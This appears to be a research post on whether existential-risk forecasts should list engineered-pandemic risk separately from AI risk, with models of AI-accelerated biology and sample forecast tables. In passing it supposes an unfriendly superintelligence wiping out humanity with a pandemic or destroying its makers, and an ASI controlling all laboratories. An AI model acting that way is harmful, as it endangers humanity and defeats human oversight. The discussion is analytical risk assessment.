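The same link makes a slowdown harder to judge, because it could prolong the period when AI can help an attacker but no ASI exists to stop one. If the hazard rate were five times as high during that period, a two-year delay would add about 0.34 percentage points of biological risk instead of 0.068. Under McAleese's assumption, the delay would still clearly reduce total risk, since it lowers AI risk by two points. But for someone who started from Ord's 10% and expected alignment to take 50 years, the delay would lower AI risk by only 0.4 points, and the added biological risk would offset most of that.

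The fivefold increase need not last through a slowdown. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that whether people can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. If companies and governments used the extra two years to bring the hazard rate back to 0.034% after the first year, the biological risk from the delay would fall to about 0.2 points, half of what that forecaster expects to gain.

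## Weighing the arguments for leaving advanced biotechnology out or putting it in

The 2020 participant left advanced biotechnology out because they expected ASI to arrive before people had time to develop it. In its strongest form, the argument has three premises:

1. **Timing.** ASI will arrive before biotechnology can cause an existential catastrophe.
2. **Oversight.** A friendly ASI, whose goals fit human interests, would oversee all later biotechnology and prevent its misuse.
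3. **Attribution.** If an unfriendly ASI uses biotechnology against people, the catastrophe counts as an AI risk.

Any biological catastrophe must happen before ASI, after a friendly ASI or after an unfriendly one, so the premises cover every case. If they are all true, biotechnology adds nothing to a forecast that already includes AI. The argument can hold even if some dangerous biotechnology already exists, as long as nothing people could make before ASI would end civilisation.

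But the conclusion needs all three premises. Without the timing premise, humanity faces some biological risk with no ASI to help. Without the oversight premise, the risk continues after a friendly ASI arrives. Without the attribution premise, a pandemic released by a hostile ASI counts as a biological risk. It is also not enough for the premises to be likely. A forecaster who is 80% sure of the timing premise, and who would put the biological risk at 0.5% if that premise were false, still has a 0.1% risk to report.

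The attribution premise is a choice to move deaths from one category of the forecast to another, which is harmless as long as the AI estimate includes them. The participant's estimate apparently did, since it allowed time for a hostile ASI to acquire the means to wipe out humanity. The other two premises are claims about the world and could be wrong.

### Whether AI would speed up biology before ASI arrives

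The timing premise is easiest to believe if biology keeps its usual pace while AI advances much faster. But AI short of ASI may speed up biology too. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He defines powerful AI, there and again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That is more than AGI requires, but it need not be ASI.

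Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

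His prediction was about medicine, not how fast weapons would improve, but general tools for altering living things can serve both purposes.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate a similar pace for technology as a whole, using an economic growth model in which discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and extra researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after matching human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

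A simple formula shows what this could do to the timing premise. Suppose AGI arrives in year A and multiplies the speed of biological progress by s, and ASI follows g years later. A capability that people would otherwise have reached in year D now arrives in year

A + (D − A)/s

A capability comes before ASI if D is earlier than A + s × g. The table uses the participant's central date for AGI, 2030, and two gaps within their range of up to four years. Each entry is a cut-off year, and any capability that people would have reached before that year without AI's help now comes before ASI.

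| Effect of AGI on biology | ASI one year after AGI | ASI four years after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 2031 | 2034 |
| Twice as fast | 2032 | 2038 |
| Ten times as fast, after a two-year lag | 2031 | 2052 |
| Ten times as fast at once | 2040 | 2070 |

If research immediately became ten times faster and the gap lasted four years, the participant would have to argue that nothing biologists could have made by 2070 without the speed-up is existentially dangerous. Even mirror-image bacteria, the participant's best example, might be made within those four years. If they were five years away when AGI arrived, the speed-up would cut that to six months, unless the scientists who gave the estimate had already allowed for AI or laboratories agreed not to make them.

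A shorter AI timeline can therefore bring the biological danger forward. With progress ten times faster after AGI, a capability otherwise due in 2050 arrives in 2032 if AGI comes in 2030, and in 2041 if AGI comes in 2040. The number of capabilities that arrive before ASI also depends heavily on how long ASI takes to follow AGI. Shortening that gap by one year reduces the number as much as AGI coming ten years earlier.

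The obvious objection, and the best defence of the timing premise, is that experiments, manufacturing and regulation slow biology down more than software. Amodei accepts much of this. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of biology in one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, and slower progress in fields such as drug development. They also allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort produces new technology. If ASI follows AGI within a year, a two-year lag removes the speed-up entirely.

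This argument is weaker for weapons than for medicines. Much of the delay in medicine comes from clinical trials, and Amodei attributes their slowness largely to the need to evaluate drugs that barely work. Attackers do not need approval, although they have no easy way to find out whether a weapon would work as intended. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think good simulations could often replace physical experiments in some fields, including synthetic biology.

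Regulation, meanwhile, can slow defenders down. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because its rules require 15 days' public notice. If AI speeds up research but not such procedures, new weapons could arrive well before defences against them.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, made a different objection, that Amodei seems to assume five to ten years of AI only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, without arguing that progress would stop there. If AI kept improving, ASI might arrive early in that period and most of the compressed progress in biology would happen afterwards. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei says he expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller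 than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Forecasters' estimates of biotechnology risk should at least be consistent with how long they expect the transition from AGI to ASI to take. Those who expect it to take months have little reason to fear a decade of accelerated biology before ASI, but a slower transition means including several years of it. The participant's range of up to four years allowed for both.

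*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports a much stranger argument against the timing premise, from a conversation with Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a sign of an alien civilisation, so some step between a lifeless star system and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If humanity has not reached that step yet, the obstacle is probably not a hostile ASI, because an ASI that colonised the universe would be visible too. That would leave dangers that arrive before ASI, which might include biotechnology.

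One reader replied that the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the hard step is in the past. Another noted that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The hard step could just as well be the origin of life, so the argument is a poor basis for any particular estimate of biological risk.

### What a friendly ASI could prevent

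*Superintelligence* also discusses the order in which humanity should want dangerous technologies to arrive. If a friendly ASI comes first, it can help people deal with the technologies that follow. Otherwise, people have to survive those technologies without its help and then face the risk from ASI as well. This argument gives a reason to prefer that ASI comes first, but no evidence that it will. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also rated the risks of waiting without ASI as low compared with the risk from its arrival, so his view of how fast people should build it did not depend on the order alone.

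Bostrom's later work suggests how much an ASI would have to do for the oversight premise to hold. In a 2018 working paper he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited capacity to prevent crimes, the world has limited capacity to govern itself, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will be willing to cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

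One kind of "black ball" technology gives small groups the power to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Cheap, easy methods for engineering a pandemic would give small groups similar power. Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. His threshold for "devastation" is the death of 15% of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, so a devastating event need not be existential.

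If the hypothesis is right, an ASI would need authority as well as intelligence, because governments could refuse to install even an excellent laboratory-monitoring system that it designed. An ASI with the power to inspect and close any laboratory on Earth might solve the problem, but whoever controlled it could also impose a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson has raised a related worry, that stronger global governance could introduce a single point of failure. A forecaster who assumes strict oversight of biology should therefore check whether the same assumption raises the estimate of AI risk.

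A friendly ASI might also have rivals. If several states each had an ASI, they might be unable to inspect each other's weapons programmes. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead. They also think reckless groups could use engineered bioweapons for blackmail, while groups that value the lives at risk, including their own members', could not credibly make such threats. Attack might also stay easier than defence, because an attacker can choose one pathogen, while defenders may have to prepare for many and then deliver protection to billions of people.

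The usual reply is that an ASI would also greatly improve defence. Regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could arguably have done it in about two. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better surveillance to help identify and stop bioterrorists. Some protection, such as filtered air or a sealed shelter, does not require knowing which pathogen is coming.

This reply is strongest for existential risk. To cause extinction, an attacker must defeat almost everybody's defences, while defenders need to save only enough people to rebuild. A friendly ASI could fail to prevent a pandemic that killed 10% of humanity and still make an existential one very unlikely.

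Forecasters also need not assume that ASI oversight would remove all of the hazard. At a constant rate based on Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, an ASI that removed 90% of the hazard would leave a risk of about 0.2% over 65 years. One that removed 99% would leave about 0.02%, which most forecasters could reasonably ignore. The size of the expected reduction therefore matters, and a forecaster can estimate it as a number.

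In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supports the oversight premise but gives reasons to doubt the timing premise. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could help avoid war and "counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers", and that existential risk without superintelligence "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. He also warns that specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons before anyone fully deploys AGI. If death rates change dramatically around that time, he expects them to rise.

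Bostrom's calculations are much less useful for estimating biological risk. They estimate when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive, so the main harm from waiting is ordinary death, mostly from ageing and disease. The starting death rate is 2.5% a year, more than 70 times Ord's constant rate of 0.034% for engineered pandemics. Doubling the death rate from the moment AGI becomes available shortens the best pause only modestly, so adding Ord's rate would hardly change it.

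In a note with the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. A forecaster of existential risk would need an analysis of the timing that minimises that risk. Bostrom had planned this as a second analysis, but he set it aside and may never finish it.

### The case for a separate line

The most direct reason to include advanced biotechnology is that some dangerous capabilities already exist, so the timing premise can't exclude them unless they are too weak to matter. Another reason is that ASI may arrive late, and a small chance of a very late arrival can account for most of the biological risk. The participant said they had not focused on other threats because they thought almost nothing would pose a real threat after ASI. That explanation addresses neither point, because both concern the years before ASI.

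Readers may also assume that a forecaster who doesn't mention a risk puts it at zero. A commenter on Tamay's list of forecasts thought that if the risks on a list added up exactly to a separate forecast of the total, this would be at least weak evidence, though not proof, that unlisted risks were close to zero. The participant's figures for the 2030s, the 2040s and the rest of the century add up to 25%, and the total was 25.6%. The participant said nearly all of that risk came from AI, so a reader who accepted this would reasonably conclude that very little was left for biology.

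Such forecasts also affect decisions about whether to wait for a safer AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concluded that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though it called any such estimate very speculative. Leaving biology out of a forecast makes waiting look less dangerous than it is.

The case for including advanced biotechnology has weaknesses. Nobody can derive the probability from data, and published estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. The estimates may also be too high as a group. A commenter on the 2020 LessWrong thread *Forecasting thread existential risk* noted that people who publish such estimates usually work on the subject, and chose it partly because they already thought the risk was high. Equally well-informed people who didn't start with that view might give lower estimates, but they rarely publish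 any.

A biotechnology estimate of 0.51% also suggests false precision when the AI estimate beside it could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. Adding it barely changes what anyone knows about the total, and readers may remember the decimal places and forget the guesswork behind them. A sceptic could fairly argue that it is more honest to say "small compared with AI" than to give a figure.

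That would be good enough if the forecaster wrote it down, preferably with an upper limit. Leaving the line out is worse, since readers may assume the risk is zero, which is a more exact claim than any of the estimates. A rough range to one significant figure avoids most of the false precision.

### The 2020 forecast with a biotechnology line

The participant could have added biotechnology without changing anything else. The table below assumes that ASI arrives at the start of 2035 and keeps the original 25.6% for everything except biotechnology. Catastrophes caused by an uncontrolled ASI are still counted under AI, whatever means it uses. The biotechnology lines cover accidents and deliberate attacks by people, including attacks aided by AI weaker than ASI. For the years after 2035, the table assumes that humanity has a 74% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe and that a friendly ASI then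 cuts the biological hazard rate by 90%.

The columns use three estimates from earlier: the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% by 2100, the 0.26% that comes from giving superforecasters three times the weight of experts, and Ord's 1 in 30 for a century. Each column spreads the risk evenly over the period its estimate covers.

| Line in the forecast | Superforecasters | Weighted average | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
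| Original forecast, including AI | 25.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Biotechnology before ASI, 2020–2035 | 0.002% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| The same, if the hazard is five times as high for the last four years | 0.004% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Biotechnology after a friendly ASI, 2035–2100 | 0.0006% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The participant could not have used the tournament, which took place two years later. It also asked about near-extinction, so its figures should be somewhat higher for existential risk as a whole. But the participant could have written something like this:

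*Biotechnology before ASI: about 0.1%, and probably below 1%. Biotechnology after a friendly ASI: below 0.2%, because I expect ASI to prevent most misuse. I count anything a rogue ASI does with biotechnology as AI risk.*

With Ord's figures, the total rises from 25.6% to about 26.1%, or 26.5% if AI raises the hazard fivefold in the last four years before ASI. With the other two columns, the total hardly changes. The participant was therefore right that biotechnology was a small part of their forecast. A forecaster less sure of an early ASI would need a larger figure. With a 10% chance that ASI doesn't arrive this century, Ord's estimate gives about 0.7% before ASI instead of 0.5%.

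The participant's forecast included alien superintelligences and other strange possibilities that added up to about half as much. On Ord's figures, biotechnology before ASI should have been included too.

### Signs that a forecast has left biotechnology out by accident

A forecaster who leaves biotechnology out on purpose can say why in a sentence. Without that sentence, readers can look for these signs that it was an oversight:

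- The forecast mentions pandemics but does not say whether engineered ones count.
- The reason for the omission covers only the years after ASI.
- The forecaster gives a wide range of dates for ASI but no biological risk for the late ones.
- AI stands in for every other new technology. One person in the 2020 thread wrote that AGI could do this "to an extent", which might be reasonable for a total but hides how much of it comes from biology.
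- The total includes biology but the dates come from AI. Another person in the thread started from Ord's 1 in 6 for all existential risks, lowered it slightly, and gave more weight to the years in which people expected AGI. Nothing suggests that the engineered pandemics in Ord's figure would follow the same schedule.
- A small remainder for "everything else" has no list of what it contains.
- An attack by a person using AI weaker than ASI fits neither the AI estimate nor the biological one.
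- No discovery in biology would change the forecast. The organisers of the 2020 thread asked people what evidence would lead them to update, and someone who had considered biotechnology should be able to name some, such as an AI-designed virus capable of causing a human pandemic.
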